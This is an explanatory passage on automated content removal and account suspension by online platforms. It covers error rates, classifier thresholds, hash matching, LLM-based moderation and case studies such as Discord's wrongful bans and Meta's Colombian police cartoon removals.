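# Automated content removal and account suspension without human review

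## What does it mean to remove a post or suspend an account without human review?

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules on what its users may post and do. A platform can remove a post, limit how many people see it, suspend an account temporarily, or close it permanently. Paid reviewers make some of these decisions. Many others are fully automated, meaning that software removes or restricts the post, or suspends the account, before anyone working for the platform has looked at the case.

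For example, during Israel's ground offensive in Gaza in 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed injured or dead people, according to Meta's page on the case, *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), and the caption tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the video under its rule on violent and graphic content and rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found that software had made both decisions "without any human review", based on a model's estimate of how likely the video was to break the rule. Meta had lowered the likelihood required for removal after the attack of 7 October, which may have made the mistake more likely. Meta restored the video, behind a warning screen, only after the Board selected the case. The Board held that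 the original removal complied with neither Meta's content policies nor its human-rights responsibilities.

### Detection, decision, notice, appeal

A moderation case can pass through four stages, and a person or a machine can handle each of them.

Detection means finding the post. Software may scan uploads as they arrive, or a person may report a post. Decision means judging that the post breaks a rule and choosing the penalty. Notice is the message that tells the user what the penalty is and the reasons for it. A reviewer can write it, or software can fill in a template. (European law also uses "notice" for a report from outside the platform, which belongs to detection.) Appeal is the user's request that the platform reconsider, which European law calls an internal complaint. A reviewer may take a fresh look at the post, or a model may score it again.

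Detecting a violation is separate from deciding what to do about it, but public debate often confuses the two, and the statistics platforms favour make that easy to do. TikTok removed 1.13 million videos in South Africa in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before any user had reported them, according to *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (Malinga, 2026). That percentage measures only detection, so it doesn't show whether reviewers watched all, some or none of the videos before removal.

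European records distinguish automated detection from automated decisions. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain each moderation decision to the affected user in a statement of reasons and to file it in a public database. The database's technical manual, the European Commission's *API and Schema*, lists one required field for detection (automated, yes or no) and another for the decision (fully automated, partially automated or not automated).

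A removal or suspension happens without human review if no person judges whether there was a violation before the platform acts. If software flags a post and a reviewer confirms the violation before the post comes down, the removal has had human review. It has not if a user reports the post and a model alone decides to remove it, because the user only alleged a violation.

A decision made by software alone is still made without human review, even if a person checks it later. Wallace reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026) that, during Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, Meta listed among its safeguards that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Until that review, the restriction would rest on software alone. Two hours is a short wait by the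 standards of ordinary users, but it could matter a good deal in the last days of a campaign.

The label "partially automated" is hard to apply when software removes copies of something a person has reviewed. Suppose a reviewer judges an image once, and software then removes ten thousand posts that contain it. Nobody has looked at those posts, some of which may have used the image to report on it or condemn it. Under the definition above, these removals are fully automated, but a platform could defend calling them partially automated because a person judged the image. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, ask for more explicit definitions of these categories because platforms appear to interpret them differently.

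The software in the image example uses matching, which compares an upload with a stored list of fingerprints of known files. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely content is to break a given rule. The platform sets a threshold, and the software acts on content that scores above it. According to research surveyed in *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), platforms identify terrorist and copyrighted material mostly by matching, while hateful content may need a mix of software and reviewers.

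### Accounts

Penalties against accounts often result from penalties against posts. A strike is a mark against an account for a violation, and enough strikes lead to restrictions or closure. Permanent closure is called account disablement, or more commonly a ban. If software both issues and counts the strikes, an account can be closed without a person having seen any part of its history.

A platform can also suspend an account without judging any of its posts. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition opposed to President Trump, in the middle of a national day of action. Legum (2026) reported in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account was offline for about 90 minutes from 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone,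 called the suspension an error and said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting can trigger automated systems. The next day, as Wallace also records, Stone gave a different explanation. He said that security systems had detected a tool built on the AI model Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that "automated protections" had wrongly acted against the account. Both explanations concern a pattern of activity rather than anything No Kings had said.

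### Counting the mistakes

A system that sorts posts can make two kinds of error. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against a post or account that did not break the platform's rules. A missed violation, or false negative, is rule-breaking content that stays up. The invented figures below show how to calculate the usual measures from these errors.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
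|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 36 | 4 (wrongful removals) | 40 |
| Left up | 14 (missed violations) | 946 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all posts that break the rules before any filtering, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of removed posts that did break the rules, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed, here 36 of 50, or 72%. Users have reason to care about precision when their posts are removed and about recall when they keep seeing abuse. A platform can usually raise one by moving the threshold, but this lowers the other.

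Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system handled correctly, is much less useful. It is 98.2% here, but a system that removed nothing would reach 95%.

Precision depends strongly on the base rate, even when the software stays the same. If the same software checks 10,000 posts of which only 50 break the rules, a base rate of 0.5%, it still catches 36 of them. It also still wrongly removes about 0.4% of innocent posts, but there are now 9,950 innocent posts, so it makes about 42 wrongful removals instead of 4. Precision drops from 90% to about 46%, which means more than half of the removals are mistakes.

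"Wrong" here means wrong by the platform's own rules. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, measures precision by comparing removals with the company's policy standard, not with any outside idea of what people should be free to say. A model that correctly applies a bad rule therefore has perfect precision. Neither the number of successful appeals nor the reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions that a platform overturns) shows how many errors the platform made, because many people with a good case never appeal.

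### Why platforms automate

Volume is the most obvious reason for acting without human review. Trujillo and colleagues counted about 630 million statements of reasons filed by eight large social platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. At thirty seconds each, reviewing them would take about 3,600 eight-hour shifts every day. The full workload would be larger, because the count covers only the EU and only cases that ended in a restriction. If one post in twenty broke the rules, as in the table above, reviewers would have to look at twenty posts to find each violation.

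Speed is another reason to automate. A violent video does most of its damage while people are watching it, so a correct decision three days later may achieve little. Malinga reports that, of the videos TikTok removed in South Africa, 98.4% came down within 24 hours of posting. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million European statements from late 2023 and early 2024 and found that automated decisions tended to come faster than manual ones. Part of this correlation may reflect the cases themselves, since platforms have reason to leave the hard ones to people.

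Platforms also automate to save money. Software costs less than reviewers, and platforms have been cutting reviewers. TikTok's moderation staff has shrunk significantly since 2024 even as its European audience has grown, as Hutchinson (2026) noted in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*. Companies also argue that automation improves moderation. Meta told the *Financial Times* that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, Wallace writes, though some Meta employees have warned that the shift is happening too fast and with too little oversight.

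The last reason is that the work harms reviewers. They may spend their shifts watching killings, torture and the sexual abuse of children, and some develop post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over such psychological injuries. When software recognises a known abuse video and removes it, one fewer person has to watch it. Any proposal to restore human review of every decision has to account for this harm.

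### How much software now decides alone

The European database gives the best public view, though a strange one. These are the labels that five of the eight platforms attached to their decisions in the second half of 2025, according to Trujillo and colleagues.

| Platform | Statements filed | Label on the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.06 million | None fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.25 million | About 91% fully automated |
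| Pinterest | 169.07 million | About 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 53.17 million | None fully automated |
| X | 0.22 million | Almost all not automated |

YouTube (51.88 million), Snapchat (2.45 million) and LinkedIn (0.18 million) filed the rest. These three platforms fall between TikTok at one end and X at the other on an overall index of automation.

TikTok alone reported roughly 154 million fully automated decisions in six months, about a quarter of everything the eight platforms filed. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest together filed nearly two thirds of the total but labelled almost none of their decisions as fully automated. Any overall percentage for social media therefore depends on how these three platforms fill in one field, and their labels conflict with their own transparency reports, which all describe heavy use of automation. X's figure deserves even less weight,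 because X files statements only about illegal content and omits ordinary enforcement of its rules.

In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Of these, 43% were fully automated, or about nine million decisions a day. That percentage does not measure the share of social media posts that software removes on its own, because most of the database has nothing to do with speech. According to the online analysis *dsa statements of reasons*, Google Shopping alone files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely about product listings that the marketplace does not accept.

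Accounts from inside Meta suggest far more automation than the zeros in the table do. Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems decide "essentially every eligible item" within a given area of moderation unless the law requires human involvement, and that people now mostly sample those decisions to measure their quality. They give no count, and "eligible" could exclude some items, but reporting on Meta's review queues fits their description. According to *Financial Times* figures that Wallace cites, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of the company's review requests by June 2026, so a user who learns that Meta has "reviewed" a post can no longer assume that a person read it. Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year.

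## How does an automated system decide to remove something?

Suppose a local reporter receives a threat and posts a screenshot of it with the caption "This is what I get for covering the council". A large platform may run the post through several checks. Software compares the image with lists of known files, and classifiers then score the image and the words for different kinds of violation. Some platforms also use a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, to apply the written policy to the post. Depending on the results, the platform's software leaves the post up, limits its reach, removes it or acts against the account. The order varies between platforms, but the first checks tend to be ones that need little computing power, because they have to cover every upload.

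### Matching against known files

Software compares files quickly by reducing each one to a short fingerprint called a hash. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so false matches are extremely rare, but anyone can evade the check by resaving the image at lower quality.

A small change to an image changes its perceptual hash only slightly, so the hash can still identify the image after resizing or re-encoding. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ are examples. PDQ turns an image into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Software counts the positions at which two strings differ and treats the images as the same if the count is below a set limit.

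A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) allowed about 83 of PDQ's 256 positions to differ, which produced a false positive rate of 1%. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation in encrypted messaging, gives 3 in 100 million as the lowest known rate. It calculates that this rate would produce about 135 wrongful matches a day among the 4.5 billion harmless images that WhatsApp users shared daily, by a 2017 estimate. A 1% rate would produce 45 million a day.

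Outsiders have little evidence of how well platforms manage this trade-off. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) found little public evaluation of how file matching copes with altered images, even though it had been in wide use for decades. An earlier survey, *SoK* (2022), reports that researchers have also devised attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ. The threats they considered include evading detection and framing other people.

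Matching works best for material that breaks the rules wherever it appears, because it ignores the caption and the person posting. YouTube's Content ID matches copyrighted sound and video in the same way. The reporter's screenshot is new, so it matches nothing on the lists and the classifiers must score it.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's score is usually a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are well calibrated, 80% of the posts that score 0.8 break the rule, so the platform can treat the score as a probability. The platform then has to decide how high a probability justifies removal.

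Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *a* the cost of a wrongful removal and *b* the cost of a missed violation. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*)*a*. Leaving it up is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost of doing nothing is *pb*. Removal is the cheaper choice when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or equivalently *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

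For spam, a platform might decide that deleting a genuine post is four times as bad as letting an advert through. Then *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. For child sexual abuse material, it might decide that a missed image is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal. Then *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, and the threshold is 0.1. The table applies different thresholds to the same 1,000 invented posts, 50 of which break the rules.

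| Threshold | Removed | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall | Total cost, spam values | Total cost, abuse values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 31 | 95% | 38% | 35 | 280 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 14 | 90% | 72% | 30 | 130 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 9 | 7 | 83% | 86% | 43 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 24 | 2 | 67% | 96% | 98 | 42 |

Lowering the threshold removes more posts and restores none, so recall rises. The extra posts have lower scores than those already removed, so a larger share of them break no rules and precision falls. The total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.8 with the spam values and 0.1 with the abuse values, even though a third of the removals at 0.1 are wrong.

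The right threshold also depends on the penalty. Hiding an image is easy to undo, but closing an account and reporting its owner to the police is not. Suppose wrongly closing an account does 30 units of harm and leaving a guilty user's account open does 10. The threshold for closure is then 0.75, while the threshold for hiding the image can stay at 0.1. A platform that uses 0.1 for both gives too little weight to the harm of wrongful closures.

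Platforms don't publish their values for *a* and *b*, but any threshold implies a ratio between them. At a threshold of 0.8, a missed violation counts a quarter as much as a wrongful removal, and at 0.4 it counts one and a half times as much. When Meta lowered its thresholds after 7 October 2023, it in effect gave more weight to missed violations, and the removal of the Al-Shifa video may have been one result. The formula works only if the scores are still calibrated, which is doubtful when a war suddenly changes what people post. It also leaves out a third option, sending uncertain cases to a reviewer.

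Meta moved in the opposite direction in 2025. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding those aimed at large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then raised its thresholds, required several layers of review for some removals and switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, and by August the reduction had passed 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Over the first quarter, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. That fits the trade-off in the table, but Meta changed several things at once, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

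### Language models as moderators

A conventional classifier learns a rule from posts that people have labelled. If the rule changes, people usually have to label new examples and retrain the classifier. An LLM can take the policy itself as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt containing instructions, the policy, the post and account details such as the user's name, biography, follower count and recent posts. The model produces a line of reasoning, a verdict and a probability for that verdict. A platform can compare the probability with a threshold, so the *a*/(*a* + *b*) rule still applies.

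A classifier that scores only the words in the reporter's screenshot will probably rate them as a threat. An LLM has the information it needs to leave the post up if it also receives the caption and a policy with an exception for people exposing threats against them.

A system can still make the wrong decision when it has the information. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies whatever written policy a developer supplies and explains its decision. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a policy in a prompt cannot fully control what such a model does. Platforms' policies are also long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words in Bluesky's and about 26,000 in Meta's.

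Meta has said the most about using LLMs in this way. In May 2025 it reported that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas, and that it was using them to clear very likely harmless posts from review queues, where a mistake would leave a violation up rather than remove an innocent post. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a test in which the newest models beat both Meta's existing automation and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

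In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use newer AI systems more widely, but only where they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026), the company tests each system against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, and people will still make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account.

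These announcements give no sample sizes and no precision or recall. A 60% cut in mistakes could be a drop from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. The examples are mostly scams, solicitation and impersonation, where a post's purpose is often easier to establish than in satire or war reporting. Meta's later claim of 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers is an average, so results for some languages or topics could be much worse. According to Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), staff told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. The Oversight Board says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it has had confidential access to the new system, but in October 2026 it was still collecting comments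 for its report.

Majumdar and colleagues ran a more informative public test. They gave several models Bluesky's policy and detailed rules from the company whose classifiers Bluesky uses, then asked the models to assess 4,000 real posts. Two of the researchers had labelled each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. The results for that sample were as follows.

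| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

The models found far more violations than Bluesky did, but they also flagged many posts that broke no rules. Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 posts, about 15 of them wrongly. If a platform had removed everything GPT-5.6 flagged, more than two thirds of the removals would have been wrong. The sample contained only 27 violations, so each one changes recall by almost four percentage points. The study also tested yes-or-no verdicts, and a platform could probably improve precision by acting only on high probabilities, though this would lower recall.

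Much of the low precision comes from how few ordinary posts break the rules. About 35% of the posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already moderated broke the rules, and Gemini 3.5's precision on them was 80%. On the posts Bluesky had moderated, its precision was 88%. A company could therefore report high precision on a test set full of violations and still make many mistakes on ordinary posts.

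With only short definitions of each violation, the models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and reduced the number of innocent posts flagged. But longer prompts cost more. Running Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, a billion posts would cost about $12 million, which is a strong reason to check most uploads by cheaper means.

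### Context that the software lacks

People who quote, satirise, report on or document abuse often use the same words and images as the abusers. To tell them apart, a moderator needs to know who is speaking and why. A hash contains none of this information. A classifier may receive only the text or the image, and an LLM receives only what the platform puts in its prompt. A profile can show that someone is a journalist, but rarely whether a particular joke is ironic.

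LLMs should handle these cases better than older classifiers, which is part of Meta's argument for using them. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes that traditional classifiers struggle with satire and changing slang. The Oversight Board's co-chairs are less confident. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

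Slurs are hard for automated systems to judge because members of the targeted group may use them among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited how automated systems handle such reclaimed language. No system reliably agreed with the judgment of the communities concerned, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions, so a platform that reads the justifications might wrongly believe it has fixed the problem.

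Information about the speaker can also cause new errors. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to English text and found that four LLMs sometimes changed their answers on whether it was hateful, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Those models are now old, but the result shows why adding account details to a prompt needs separate testing.

When Majumdar and colleagues tested models with the full policy, none flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified accounts belonging to news media, universities, governments and similar bodies. They chose these accounts because they expected harmful content to be rare there, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would treat graphic footage from a war, especially when an unknown witness posts it.

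### Three sources of error

A mistaken removal can come from the model, the rule or the stored list. The error is in the model if it classifies the reporter's screenshot of a threat as the reporter's own threat. Better training, more context or a higher threshold can reduce such errors.

A badly written rule causes problems even if the model applies it perfectly. If a policy bans every post containing a threat and makes no exception for victims, a better model will remove victims' posts more reliably. Internal quality checks may miss the problem because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the reviewers use the same rulebook as the system. Vague rules allow conflicting readings. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about whether a post was rude, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

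The stored list can be wrong. If someone has added a harmless picture to a list of banned images, for example, the software will match and remove every copy. Neither a higher classifier threshold nor stricter matching will help, because the copies are the same picture, so someone has to correct the list. An entry can also be right for some posts and wrong for others, as when a news report includes a terrorist group's video.

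Ordinary software bugs can add to all of these. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

### Equally accurate models can disagree

Some of a classifier's mistakes depend on chance because its training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Two training runs can therefore produce models that are equally accurate overall but misclassify different posts. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

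In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a leading public model. For 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave conflicting verdicts. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

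The researchers' comparison to a judge flipping a coin in a third of cases overstates the effect, because a text counts towards the 34% even if only one version disagrees with the other 34. On average, two versions disagreed on about 8% of texts, so swapping one version for an equally good one would have changed about one verdict in twelve. When versions conflicted, the split was typically about 86% to 14%. The test texts were also deliberately difficult, so disagreement on everyday posts would probably be lower.

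Hard cases explain only part of this disagreement. The versions disagreed more often where human annotators had also disagreed, but they sometimes conflicted on texts on which the annotators all agreed. The rate of conflict also varied by the group attacked. For the first classifier, it was about 35% for texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for texts attacking women or men.

Gomez and colleagues tested much smaller models than the LLMs that platforms now use. Evidence on newer models is mixed. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, cites earlier findings that LLMs often disagree markedly about the same content. Majumdar and colleagues found more agreement between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, the two models had almost identical precision and recall and usually chose the same label, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The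 score was higher on the other posts. These studies compare different models, so they don't show how much an LLM's decisions would change if a company retrained it with another seed. The company could find out by training several versions and comparing them. A user sees only one decision and can't tell whether an equally accurate model would have left the post up.

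## How does scale multiply a single error?

Even a low error rate can do a lot of damage on a large platform. Software that checks a billion posts makes many mistakes even if it is almost always right, and someone who posts every day is more likely to be affected by one. When a platform applies one judgement to every copy of an image, a single mistake can remove them all.

### Many posts, few violations

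Suppose a platform receives 1 billion posts, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, break its rules. Its classifier has a recall of 90%, so it removes 900,000 of them. It also has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly removes 999,000 of the 999 million posts that follow the rules. Its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 900,000 out of 1,899,000, or 47%.

With a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, precision is

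*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Rearranging this gives the highest false positive rate that a platform can afford if it wants a precision of *P*:

*f* = *r* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *P*)/*P*.

To reach 96% precision at the same recall, the classifier can wrongly remove only about one innocent post in 27,000 (*f* = 0.9 × 1/999 × 1/24, or 0.00375%). The table shows the results for this and other rates, with 900,000 correct removals in each row.

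| False positive rate | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 99,900 | 90% |
| 0.00375% | about 37,500 | 96% |
| 0.001% | 9,990 | 99% |

Volume has no effect on precision. If the platform had received a million posts, the first classifier would still have had a precision of 47%, but it would have made 999 wrongful removals instead of 999,000. A growing company can therefore wrong more people even as its precision improves.

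A platform would struggle to confirm such a low false positive rate by checking ordinary posts. Reviewers would have to check about 80,000 innocent posts and find no wrongful removals to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.00375%. Checking removals takes much less work. If precision is 96%, a random sample of 400 removals will contain about 16 mistakes, enough to estimate precision to within about two percentage points. But a sample of removals contains no missed violations, so it can't measure recall.

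A platform can also raise precision by using the same classifier where violations are more common. Suppose users report a million posts and 20% of them break the rules. With the same error rates, the first classifier would remove 180,000 posts correctly and 800 wrongly, a precision of 99.6%. Real results would probably be worse, because innocent posts that attract reports often look like violations. The platform would also miss every violation that nobody reports.

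Precision can also fall because enforcement is working. If a campaign against spammers cuts the share of posts that break the rules to 0.01%, the same classifier's precision drops from 47% to 8%.

### Many posts by one person

A user who posts often is more likely to suffer a mistake at some point. If each post has a probability *p* of wrongful removal and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* posts is

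1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an automated system wrongly removes one post in 10,000 (0.01%), someone who posts 1,000 times a year has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful removal that year and a 39% chance over five years. The one-year chance is 63% for a newsroom that publishes 10,000 posts a year and 1% for someone who posts 100 times a year.

Among 10 million people who each post 1,000 times a year, about 950,000 would have at least one post wrongly removed during the year, and about 47,000 would have two or more. A platform that counts strikes without considering how much a person posts will mistake some frequent posters for repeat offenders.

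Errors are unlikely to be independent. A person who reclaims slurs, writes in a dialect that the software handles badly or documents a war faces a higher risk with every post. In an extreme case, all the errors fall on 1% of users, whose posts each have a 1% chance of wrongful removal. The average across the platform is still 0.01%, and the 10 million users still suffer about a million wrongful removals a year. But 99% of them now never experience one, while the other 100,000 average ten each and could easily lose their accounts despite being innocent.

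### One judgement for many copies

Suppose 10,000 people post the same harmless image, and any single judgement of it has a 2% chance of being wrong. The platform can judge each copy separately, or judge the image once and apply the result to every copy. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the number of mistakes typically varies around its average.

| | Each copy judged separately | One judgement for all copies |
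|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 1,400 |
| Likely results | Usually between 170 and 230 mistakes | 98% chance of none, 2% chance of 10,000 |

If the probability of error is *p*, the number of errors across *N* copies has a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) when each copy is judged separately and *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) when one judgement applies to all of them. The second is larger by a factor of √*N*, which is 100 for the 10,000 copies here. Errors that share a cause are called correlated.

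Most real systems fall between these extremes. A classifier that scores 10,000 differently worded posts about the same protest will tend to make similar mistakes on many of them. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two verdicts, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 141.

The average number of mistakes also does not show whether people can still see the image. With separate judgements, about 9,800 copies stay up, but if a shared judgement is wrong, the image disappears from the platform. That is a much greater loss if the image is evidence of a crime or criticism of a government.

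On the other hand, a shared mistake is easier to notice and repair. Suppose 2% of affected users appeal. With separate judgements, the platform receives about four appeals, and each success restores one post. With a shared mistake, it receives about 200 appeals about the same image, and one correction can restore all 10,000 copies. The platform can also take more care over a decision it makes only once. If two reviewers must agree before it bans an image, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrongful ban falls to 0.04%. The benefit is smaller if both reviewers rely on the same misleading rule.

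### The Discord bans

Discord, a chat service, compares uploads with known harmful material. Because harmless images sometimes resemble that material, the company intended a match to pause the user's uploads until a member of staff had reviewed the case. In 2026 a bug mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts instead. According to Discord's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), the bug also kept bans in place after staff had cleared the users.

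Discord's wrongful bans began in May and continued until early July. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, the company's chief technology officer, counted about 8,000, plus 200 over the final weekend. The support team counted 8,200, plus the same 200. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes one user who reported being permanently suspended for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot. Press coverage focused on grid-like pictures such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories, but Vishnevskiy said these explained only the last 200 bans and that other harmless images had triggered the rest.

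Public complaints exposed the problem. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) traces the controversy to a user's post claiming that Discord's moderation system treated any square grid as malicious. Dellinger reports that the company finally took notice after the 200 weekend bans. But 200 was not an unusual number, since the bug had been causing an average of more than 120 bans a day even if it began on 1 May. The weekend was probably different because users could see what their images had in common.

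Overall error rates would have been a poor way to detect the problem. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so 8,200 bans affected about 0.004% of them. Counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that remained banned would have been more useful, because that number should have been close to zero.

Discord fixed the bug and said that it had unbanned everyone affected, so users did not each have to win an appeal. In a community note, a correction that users can attach to someone else's post on X, users disputed that everyone had regained access. Discord invited people who still had problems to reply to its thread.

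An earlier wave of Discord bans also had a single trigger. According to TechIssuesToday, a harmless announcement in the game Marvel Rivals set off Discord's child-safety filters, and Discord later offered wrongly banned users three months of its paid subscription.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the post sixteen months later. It had received three views and no user reports, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). A moderation system that relied on user reports would probably never have examined it.

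The removal happened because a reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations in Meta's Media Matching Service. These banks store files that the company has already judged. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or to search existing posts as well, which is how an old comment can be removed. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to this kind of bank, so either both made the same mistake or the check didn't work as intended.

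Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals, a success rate of 98%. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so the software could go on removing other copies. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal to Meta because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, on violence and incitement, but Meta later accepted that this decision was also wrong.

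These appeals offer a rough real-life version of the comparison above. The bank was wrong about every copy, while reviewers who looked at the removals case by case rejected five of 215 appeals, or about 2%. Meta later reversed all the removals, which implies that those five rejections were also mistakes.

Meta had a system for spotting such problems, and the removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers around the time the user's post came down. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry and taken the cartoon out of the bank. Meta reversed all the remaining removals, and any resulting strikes and restrictions, only after the Board selected the case.

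The 215 appeals give only a minimum for the total number of removals, which is not public. Meta verified the total but barred the Board from disclosing it, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board called the effect "extremely disproportionate" given the number of posts removed, even for a company of Meta's size.

The Board recommended that Meta re-examine the entry itself when appeals often succeed, and that it limit how long this takes. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, some teams already met the first recommendation, and the company expected more to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses enforcement against a group of matching files after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals, so that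 reviewers can look again. Meta said that for some established banks, teams pulled out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. Reviewers could also move harmless images to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies from removal.

Meta declined a third recommendation, to publish error rates for its banks under each policy. It argued that matching is one part of a larger system and that a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a reasonable objection to treating a bank's error rate as the platform's overall error rate. The Board had also asked Meta to publish the number of posts removed because of wrong entries, and Meta's argument is a weaker reason for withholding that number.

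### Lists shared between companies

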